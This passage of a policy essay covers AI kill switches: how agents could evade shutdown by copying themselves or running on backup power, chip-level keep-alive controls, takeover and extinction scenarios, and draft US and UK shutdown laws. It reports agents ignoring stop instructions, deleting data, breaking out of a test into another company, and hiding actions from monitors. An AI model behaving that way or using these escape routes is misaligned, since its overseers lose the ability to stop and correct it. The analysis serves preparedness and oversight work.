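Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They also think even a successful court case could take too long. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) reports the warning that an agent might copy itself in the meantime.

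An operator can make it take longer to copy the file out by limiting how fast data may leave the building. At 10 megabits a second, the same file would take more than nine days. That would prevent a hurried escape, but it is still less than the 11 days that passed in July before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate.

Some agents can resume after a power cut without copying a model. An agent is often a small program that sends requests to a model in another company's data centre. If someone cuts the power to the program's computer, another copy of the program can start elsewhere within seconds and use the same model. People who want to stop such an agent have to block its access to the model, so they need the help of the company that serves it.

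### Stopping copies all over the world

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, has studied what governments could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics and power grids over a wide area. This would also disable hospitals, water pumps and communications, and another nuclear power might mistake it for the start of an attack.

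A worldwide internet shutdown would do less physical damage. It could slow the AI's spread and keep its copies from coordinating. But Vermeer warns that such measures would severely disrupt essential services and would probably not be fully effective, because the internet spans the world and has so many alternative routes. A copy on a computer with its own power supply would also keep running offline.

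The third option is to release specialised software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and compete with it for computing resources, and "hunter/killer" AI would find and disrupt its copies. These tools would be more selective, but they are still speculative. Their makers might lose control of them too, and nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated AI.

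Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread globally. The first two options would also hurt everyone who depends on electricity or the internet, even if they failed to stop the AI. That makes it much more valuable to stop a system while it is still in one building.

### Chips that stop without permission

Another approach is to build the switch into the chips. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a keep-alive signal. Each data centre chip would have to receive a message from the authorities every minute, or it would stop. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar chip that runs only with a valid operating licence.

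With a keep-alive signal, the AI stops unless somebody keeps giving it permission to run, whereas an ordinary kill switch leaves it running until somebody acts. Batteries and diesel can't keep it running without that permission. Nobody has to find the building either, provided the authorities know which chips to refuse. If they don't know, they have to stop many innocent users' chips as well.

A shorter interval between signals lets people stop a system sooner but makes it more vulnerable to network failures. If a chip needs permission every minute, people can stop it within about a minute of deciding to, but a two-minute network failure stops it too. A grid agent on such chips could fail during a storm, when operators had the most work. A chip that needs permission once a day can survive most network failures, but a dangerous system may run for almost a day after people decide to stop it.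 An attacker who could block the signal could also shut down any function that relied on the chips.

Versions of the technology already exist, Axios reports, but the Center for a New American Security says that developers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips. Older chips without it would keep working for years, and since one copy of a model might need only 16 chips, even a small stock of old ones could matter. The method is promising for future data centres, but it offers little help with an agent running today.

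### When pulling the plug works

Hall quotes Vermeer as saying that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Vermeer calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. In early 2026, for example, an agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. It ignored repeated instructions to stop, and Yue had to do the digital equivalent of pulling the plug, Fortune (2026) reports.

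Yue saw the damage as it happened, knew where the agent was running and had every reason to stop it. OpenAI could also stop its agents in July, but too late to protect Hugging Face. Vermeer's point about technical difficulty holds in both cases, but it does not settle whether people will notice in time. Vermeer also doubts that companies have enough incentive to use a switch, since a shutdown loses them business.

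The essay *Un-unpluggability* treats being hard to switch off as a property of how a system relates to its surroundings. On that view, the same model could be easy to stop in one place and nearly impossible to stop in another. Cutting its power is likely to work when three things are true:

- **People know where it is running.** They can name the building and the racks, and they know whether another site will take over automatically.
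- **There are few copies.** People can reach all of them before the AI can make more.
- **The operator is willing.** Someone with access to the site will cut the power downstream of the batteries and generators, or shut those down too.

A utility can make most of the preparations for cutting an agent's power before giving it any authority. It could run the model on two racks in its own building, limit how fast data can leave them, and fit a manual breaker between the batteries and the servers. The conventional grid controls should have a separate power supply so that they keep running when the agent stops. Staff could then practise the cut while the conventional controls are in charge and measure the time from the first alarm until the last server shuts down.

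If the model runs in a cloud provider's data centre, the utility does not control the breaker or the number of copies, but it can still control the agent's connection to the grid. If that connection runs through a single cable in the control room, an operator can unplug it to block the agent's commands without having to find the model. The utility would also have to cancel any other access the agent had acquired, and someone else would still have to stop the model before it did harm elsewhere.

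## Whether AI could do without people, and people without AI

A utility that shuts down its AI agent has to run the grid without it, and an AI that got rid of the utility's staff would have to do without the people who still deliver the fuel, repair the lines, maintain the cooling and make the chips. Some people find this reassuring, reasoning that an AI able to plan ahead would not disable its human workforce because it would soon lose its own electricity.

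### How long the power would last without staff

Nobody has tested how long a whole power grid would run without people. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a detailed answer to a reader's question, Una drew on months spent in power plant control rooms to estimate how long North American plants would run if their staff vanished within hours.

| Type of plant | Time it might run unattended | What would probably stop it |
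|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | An unanswered alarm, or no coal in the bunkers |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A step that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The grid would fail sooner than most of the plants, because each plant that drops out puts more strain on the rest. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) likewise says fossil-fuel plants would run for at most 24 hours without a continuous fuel supply. When Una wrote, coal produced about half of American electricity. It now produces less than a fifth, but gas plants have replaced much of it, and the pipelines that supply them also need staff and power.

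Both estimates assume that nobody is at the controls. An AI that had taken over the control rooms could answer the alarms itself, so it would have more time. Una also considered a slower collapse, in which a few operators remain and cut off whole districts to keep power on in the rest. Coal plants typically had 45 to 60 days of fuel on site, which they could stretch to six months at lower output, and nuclear plants could run for a year or more before refuelling. An AI could likewise cut off cities and keep the electricity for its data centres. It would still need something to push coal onto the conveyor and repair fallen lines, but it might have months to arrange this instead of a day.

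A single copy of a model might last even longer. If it needs 30 kW, it uses 720 kWh a day. In a sunny place, 1 kW of solar panels produces about 5 kWh a day, so 144 kW of panels, covering roughly three tennis courts, would be enough with batteries for nights and cloudy spells. National Geographic suggests that an automated solar and battery system could run unattended for weeks or possibly years.

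Broken hardware would then be the main threat. If the copy needs 16 chips and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that none fails is 0.95^16, or about 44%. Spare chips would help only if something could install them. Losing its human workforce would therefore cripple an AI that relied on thousands of copies, but a single copy might survive for years, though it couldn't grow.

### What machines would have to take over

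Ajeya Cotra, the METR investigator who found the July incident alarming, calls AI that no longer needs people *self-sufficient AI*. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined it as a set of AI systems, with all their supporting machinery, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. These systems would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build and repair the robots that did all this.

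Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated the question with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee agree that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year that are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee places more emphasis on the limits of their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

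The number of robots working at any one time depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would make about 10 million in ten years. But if each robot lasted only a week, about 100,000 would be working at any one time in the tenth year.

Lee also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a data centre depends on a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when a machine jams. Much of the knowledge is unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good reason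 to train AI on these tasks, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has counted them. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number of people as it falls, because the danger changes long before that number reaches zero. If a few thousand people were enough, an AI might be able to coerce them or find that many willing helpers.

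An AI might not have to build the robots, either. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. Too few capable robots exist today for this to make an AI self-sufficient, but sales of ordinary, useful robots could change that without anyone intending it.

### Why an AI might keep people working

In 2025, Michael Vermeer's team at RAND examined the extreme case, asking whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, their starting hypothesis was that no scenario could show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it.

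Nuclear weapons probably could not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But the team thought a combination of engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

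The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and the ability to carry on without people. To meet the last requirement, it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, and today it would probably lose its power and spare parts before it had finished.

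This is a good argument against a sudden extermination in the next few years by an AI that plans carefully, but a much weaker one against an AI that takes control and leaves people alive. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control could order some people to act against others, as past regimes have done, and would be in no hurry. It could keep people working until machines could replace them.

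Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world while still depending on people for physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, but hopes people would refuse.

People would find it hard to stop an AI by refusing to work. The AI would not have to persuade or threaten most of the people it needed, because they already keep the power on for their own reasons. An engineer who repairs a transmission line supplies hospitals and homes as well as data centres, and earns the same wages whoever uses the electricity. A strike that cut off the AI would also cut off the strikers' families, unless the strikers could disconnect the data centres separately. The AI would have to put pressure only on the much smaller number of people who could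 do that.

Dependence also doesn't restrain a system that fails to take it into account. For example, OpenAI's agents knocked out the service that supplied their own software. An agent acting recklessly or by mistake could similarly cut off electricity that both it and people rely on.

### When switching it off costs too much

People can also come to depend on an AI, and then they may not turn it off even if they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the book's website, they point out that AI runs in corporate data centres and that companies are reluctant to shut down a source of revenue. When companies saw signs that models might try to copy themselves to outside computers, they found reasons to dismiss each one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a capable AI could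 arrange to run on computers that people would not want to turn off.

Redundancy makes a service even harder to shut down, because people have to stop it in every data centre where it can restart. Other businesses that build on the service also have a reason to oppose a shutdown.

A simple rule shows what this does to a decision. Suppose that shutting down a suspect system costs *C* and prevents a harm of *H*, which will otherwise occur with probability *p*. Shutting down is worthwhile on average when:

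*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*

If the AI could cause $1 billion in harm and the utility can return to its old controls for $100,000 in the first year, a 0.01% chance of that harm is enough to justify shutting the AI down. Ten years later, the old controls are gone, and a shutdown would cause blackouts costing $200 million. The chance of harm must now be 20% to justify a shutdown, which is 2,000 times higher. People therefore need far stronger evidence to shut the AI down, even though it may be no safer than before.

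The company that runs the AI may also bear only part of the harm. If its share is $100 million and it must pay the full $200 million cost of the shutdown, it would lose money by shutting down even if it were certain of the disaster.

### Two forecasts, tested on one control room

Two influential papers from 2025 disagree mainly about whether people will let their dependence grow this far. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. People influence these systems partly by voting, buying and striking, and partly because the systems need them. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.

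If AI replaces most human labour, people have less influence over businesses and governments. Wages stop being the main source of spending, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that gain from the change can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Those who keep people in charge lose out to competitors who do not. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent human disempowerment or even extinction, and say nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

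The case is strongest on incentives and weakest on how far the process would go. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* also raises the objection that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far better than they are at some task. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier software replaced people at narrow tasks and left them to decide when to use it, but AI may take over that decision too.

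The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI will keep becoming more capable but think people can prevent it from acquiring too much power. Their example is a nuclear reactor, where narrow automatic tools handle tasks too fast for a person, and people control the plant as a whole. They oppose requiring human approval for every action, because reviewers would approve actions without checking them, or a firm that did check would lose out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring, restricted access, automatic shut-offs and actions that people can reverse.

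They also expect market forces to help, since a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, and a system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. They want regulation where firms can make others pay for accidents. Their analysis excludes military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends partly on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI as a tool. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters tied statistically with a team of the ten best AI systems. This fits the prediction, but the professionals had been far ahead a year earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI was nearly three times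 as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people often give to charity willingly, so this is not persuasion against self-interest, but the result still shows that trained people are not near the limit of how persuasive it is possible to be.

Critics doubt that organisations are as careful as the forecast requires. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The example shows that people can come to use an AI widely before it is proven reliable if no regulator prevents it. It is a poor guide to how operators of a nuclear plant would behave, because regulators can close the plant.

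In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The July incident suggests they are right about the methods, since ordinary isolation and monitoring would probably have contained OpenAI's agents. But it also suggests they are too optimistic that people will use those methods.

California's grid agents are a useful test of the two views. The outage review they help with used to take about five analysts working eight hours a day. At present this looks like normal technology, because people still make the final decisions and the analysts could presumably go back to the old method.

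Now suppose that with the agents' help the daily review takes ten hours of human time, and that the operator doesn't replace analysts who retire, so after some years only two remain. They still approve every decision, so the organisation chart shows people in control. If the agents then have to stop, the two analysts can do only 16 of the 40 hours of work needed each day, and the backlog grows by 24 hours of work a day. The backlog would grow even with all five analysts still employed if power companies had begun submitting twice as many requests because reviews were quick.

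Nobody in this example has given up control on purpose, and Kulveit and colleagues expect control to be lost in the same way. Competition, which they consider the main driver, is weaker here because a grid operator has no rival to take its customers. Pressure to save money would have much the same effect, though more slowly, and a regulator could prevent that by requiring the operator to keep enough analysts. So both forecasts are possible for this control room. To find out which is coming true, the operator should count every year how many people could do the control room's current work without the agents, because a fall in that number matters more than who signs the approvals.

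### Keeping the ability to run it by hand

The practical remedy is a *manual fallback*, a tested way for people to run the function when the AI is off. Two failures that did not involve AI show how much difference a fallback makes.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. At one company, operators watched the cursor move across the screen and could not get control back. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried remote commands to substations. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. More than two months later, workers still had to operate some breakers by hand.

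On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not receive the correction. Somebody had to restart each of those in a special mode, often using a recovery key, and delete a file. Hospitals went back to paper records and postponed some treatment. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up.

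| | Ukraine, 2015 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Remote control of about 30 substations | About 8.5 million computers |
| How people kept going | Closed breakers by hand | Used paper, or stopped work |
| When service returned | Within 1–6 hours | Hours for some, five days or more for others |
| When the systems recovered | Some still out after two months | About 97% after six days |

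The Ukrainian distributors restored power long before they repaired the computers, because the breakers still worked by hand and the staff knew how to use them. Delta had planes and crews but no quick way to match them up without software. An organisation that switches off a dangerous AI could be in either position. Stopping the AI may take minutes, as withdrawing the update did, but restoring the function may take days.

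McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. For a grid operator, the plan could have five parts:

1. **List every task the agent performs** and name the people or conventional controls that would take it over.
2. **Decide what can wait.** Keeping supply and demand in balance cannot, but routine maintenance can.
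3. **Keep the essentials where the agent and its network cannot affect them.** These include printed network diagrams, telephone numbers, keys and recovery passwords.
4. **Employ enough people for the worst day**, including crews who can reach the substations.
5. **Practise with the agent switched off**, and record how long each step takes.

The number of crews sets a simple limit on speed:

time to restore = number of sites × time per site / number of crews

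If each of the 30 substations takes one crew an hour, ten crews can finish the work in about three hours. If the company keeps only two crews to save money, the work takes 15 hours. The formula assumes that crews can work in parallel and that roads are open, so the work would take longer in a winter storm.

Practice also maintains the skills that people lose when they only supervise. The first drills should take place when demand is low and the conventional controls are ready. Later ones should include nights, heatwaves and staff who have never worked without the agent. Ten successful drills in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence, so an annual exercise is weak evidence of reliability. Sixty successes in a row, or one a month for five years, lower that limit to about 5%. If the staff can't take over within the time the grid can tolerate, the operator should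 reduce what the agent does until they can.

Running a system by hand still requires conventional automatic equipment for tasks that must be done within milliseconds, and this equipment has to work without the AI. It should also come from a different supplier than the AI, or at least not receive the same updates, because one faulty update could otherwise disable both the AI and its replacement.

The hardest part of the plan may be limiting the agent's performance. Suppose an agent can safely run power lines at 95% of their capacity, while people with conventional tools can manage only 80%. The extra capacity saves money every day, and new factories and homes will come to rely on it. When the agent stops, operators have to reroute or cut about a sixth of the power on those lines. To be able to switch the agent off when demand is high, they have to keep that much capacity in reserve or decide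 beforehand which customers will lose their supply.

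## Deciding who may order a shutdown

A utility can switch off its own agent at any time. If the agent runs on a developer's servers and is harming other people, someone else may need the authority to stop it, and the developer and its customers may object. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) report in their Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. They warn that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

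A workable law must settle those questions and several others, including who pays if the order was a mistake. Two proposals settle them differently. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in Congress on 23 July. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs.

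| Decision | American bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Models that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year | Data centres, and AI systems they make available to many people in the UK or to essential services |
| What triggers an order? | An incident that has already occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI is contributing to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk |
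| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of State, a cabinet minister |
| How fast? | No deadline for the decision | No deadline for the decision, but a report to Parliament within seven days |
| What stops? | Anything from one user's access to the whole model | An AI system or an entire data centre |
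| How can the company object? | It can petition the Secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days | It can go to the High Court if officials step in to enforce the rules |
| Who pays for a mistake? | The bill has no provision for compensation | The High Court may order compensation in enforcement cases |

### What would trigger the American power

The American bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off or suspend its users, and shut it down completely. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees this ability (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup system. For a power grid, having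 a backup may matter more than being able to shut the model down.

The revenue test may leave out the newest models. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model released in February 2027 would have no revenue for 2026, so the law would not cover it until January 2028. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the emergency power as one for models that cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader. It lists four kinds of incident, and only one of them requires any harm:

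- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context".

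The agent that deleted a company's database against instructions might qualify under the last of these, if its model were large enough. The power is narrow in another respect, because the Secretary may give an order only once an incident "has occurred", not on a credible warning of an attack. This limit matters less than it seems, since a model caught hiding its actions has already caused an incident, even if it has hurt nobody.

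A bigger weakness is that the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in that breach, yet the bill might not cover a repeat. A lawyer could argue that the bill would still apply because the agents left the test when they broke into another company. Congress could settle the question by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

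Reporting would also be slow, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the break-in ended. A system losing money at Knight Capital's rate would pass the bill's $100 million threshold in about ten minutes.

A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for breaking the other rules. A model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make its owner switch it off. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take time.

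In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and he will hold his party's fourth-ranking post in the House. Before the elections, Donald Trump threatened to veto Democratic legislation, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few policy areas with bipartisan support.

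### What governments can already do

The American government has already forced a leading model offline without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

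The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the case showed the government has enormous power and no coherent legal standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). This is a good reason to write a standard into law. But Lieu and Moran's bill would leave export controls as they are, so an official who could not meet the bill's conditions might use those controls instead.

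Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that the people who run it can oversee it, stay alert to automation bias and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The rule covers AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, water or gas. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones it to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

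The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. This power applies only in the European market, and the Commission would normally use it after an investigation, so it is poorly suited to an attack that lasts five days.

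California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but it does not let the state order a shutdown. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Congress may also limit what states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival to Lieu's bill, would have barred new state rules on incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective.

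China has made loss of control part of its emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 covers AI security incidents, and that a Chinese standards body later added "prevent loss of control" to its principles for governing AI. These principles are guidance and do not oblige developers to build a kill switch.

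The British government rejected an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue* (2026). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. He said in Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure.

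That argument is strong for a model running abroad, but weaker when the computers are in Britain or when the danger comes from a British hospital's own connection to a foreign model. The government seems to accept the second point. In the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) to the same bill, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposed letting ministers order essential services to disable or stop using a supplier's product that threatens national security. Such an order would leave the model running but could cut off its access to the power grid's systems. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems.

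### A kill switch that already works

Financial markets offer a precedent. Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange they use. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest. Its compliance staff must always be able to cancel orders themselves or reach somebody who can.

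Stopping trades is much easier than stopping an AI agent. Unfilled orders sit on a limited number of exchanges, which all record them and have a standard command for cancelling them. An order cannot copy itself to another exchange or delay its own cancellation, as an agent might. When one firm cancels its orders, others usually keep trading, whereas shutting down a model may interrupt thousands of organisations that have no substitute ready. A trading firm also loses its own money while it hesitates, as Knight did, so it has a strong incentive to stop quickly.

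This switch cancels waiting orders but does not reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. That limit matters for AI, but a developer could copy two parts of the arrangement by keeping a record that links every agent to a responsible person and always having someone on call with the authority to stop it.

### Abuse, mistakes and foreign rivals

A government could realistically use a safety power to punish a company it dislikes. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 and that a federal judge found this was likely unlawful retaliation. The American bill's trigger is broad enough to invite such misuse, since officials could claim that almost any advanced model had hidden an "intention". The company's quickest appeal is to the Secretary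 who gave the order. The order stays in force throughout this process, which can take a week because the company has 48 hours to petition and the Secretary has five days to reply.

Supporters can reply that the June order had even fewer safeguards. The bill requires a report to Congress and allows the company to go to court. An expiry date would be a better protection, but the bill lacks one. Baroness Lloyd's amendments offer a useful model, though they serve a different purpose. They would let ministers make certain urgent regulations without Parliament's approval, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. A shutdown order could similarly lapse after three days unless a judge confirmed it. Three days would be enough to contain many incidents, and the limit would discourage anyone from using an order to pursue a vendetta.

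An honest official might also shut down the wrong system or act at the wrong time. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses would suddenly lose services they rely on. The American bill would require Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident, and customers may learn of it after it takes effect. The Secretary should also have to weigh the harm a shutdown would cause and begin with the smallest measure that would work. If one customer's agents are attacking hospitals, suspending that customer's account may be enough.

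Compensating developers for mistaken shutdowns would also give them less reason to argue while an attack continues. But an official who fears a large bill may wait too long to order a shutdown. A public fund could reduce that fear, provided that courts judged the order by what the official reasonably knew at the time. The fund should also cover customers, such as a hospital that loses its scheduling system, because they are not at fault.

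Some critics think the switch itself would be dangerous, as in the headline of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Anyone who could forge an order or take over the shutdown mechanism could disable every service that used the model. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how much damage a single route into millions of computers can do, even without an attacker. Under the American bill, however, the Secretary would order the company to act and the company's staff would carry out the order, so the government would have no remote control of its own. Staff can confirm the order through a separate channel and require two people to approve the command. Each model and region should have a separate shutdown mechanism, so that one stolen password cannot stop everything.

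Foreign competition is a harder problem. Being able to stop a model probably costs little for a company that earns $500 million from it, but its customers could move to a rival within hours of a shutdown. The June order also showed customers abroad that Washington could cut them off without warning. In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called emergency shutdown powers a "vital safety net", but ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. If they switch to models that anybody can download and run, no government will be able to recall the copies. Clear limits on the American shutdown power would reduce foreign customers' incentive to switch, but wouldn't remove it.

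Even a lawful shutdown order can be hard to carry out. Axios points out that there is no actual red button, because the most capable systems run across many computers. Backup power and hidden copies can also defeat an order. The American bill is especially weak here because the Secretary would direct the order at the AI company, which may itself have lost control of the system. Sobel's amendment would also cover data centre operators, who would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. A law that combined this broader coverage with the American bill's graduated measures would be better than either proposal.

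### An emergency plan with a name at every step

Even a good law leaves many decisions for the first few hours of an incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of such an incident and on criteria for detecting one. It also recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. Containment has to be fast and flexible, because it may fail if the AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

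A severity scale could set the threshold for ordering a shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose one with five levels, but at level 5 corrective measures no longer work and few ways of containing the system remain. A plan that lets nobody order a shutdown before level 5 would therefore act too late. Gruetzemacher (2026) suggests circuit breakers set in advance, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, so that officials would not have to agree on a threshold during a crisis.

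Somani and colleagues assign tasks to groups such as developers and governments. An actual emergency needs one person responsible for each decision. For an American utility whose agent runs on a developer's servers, the plan might look like this:

| Step | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
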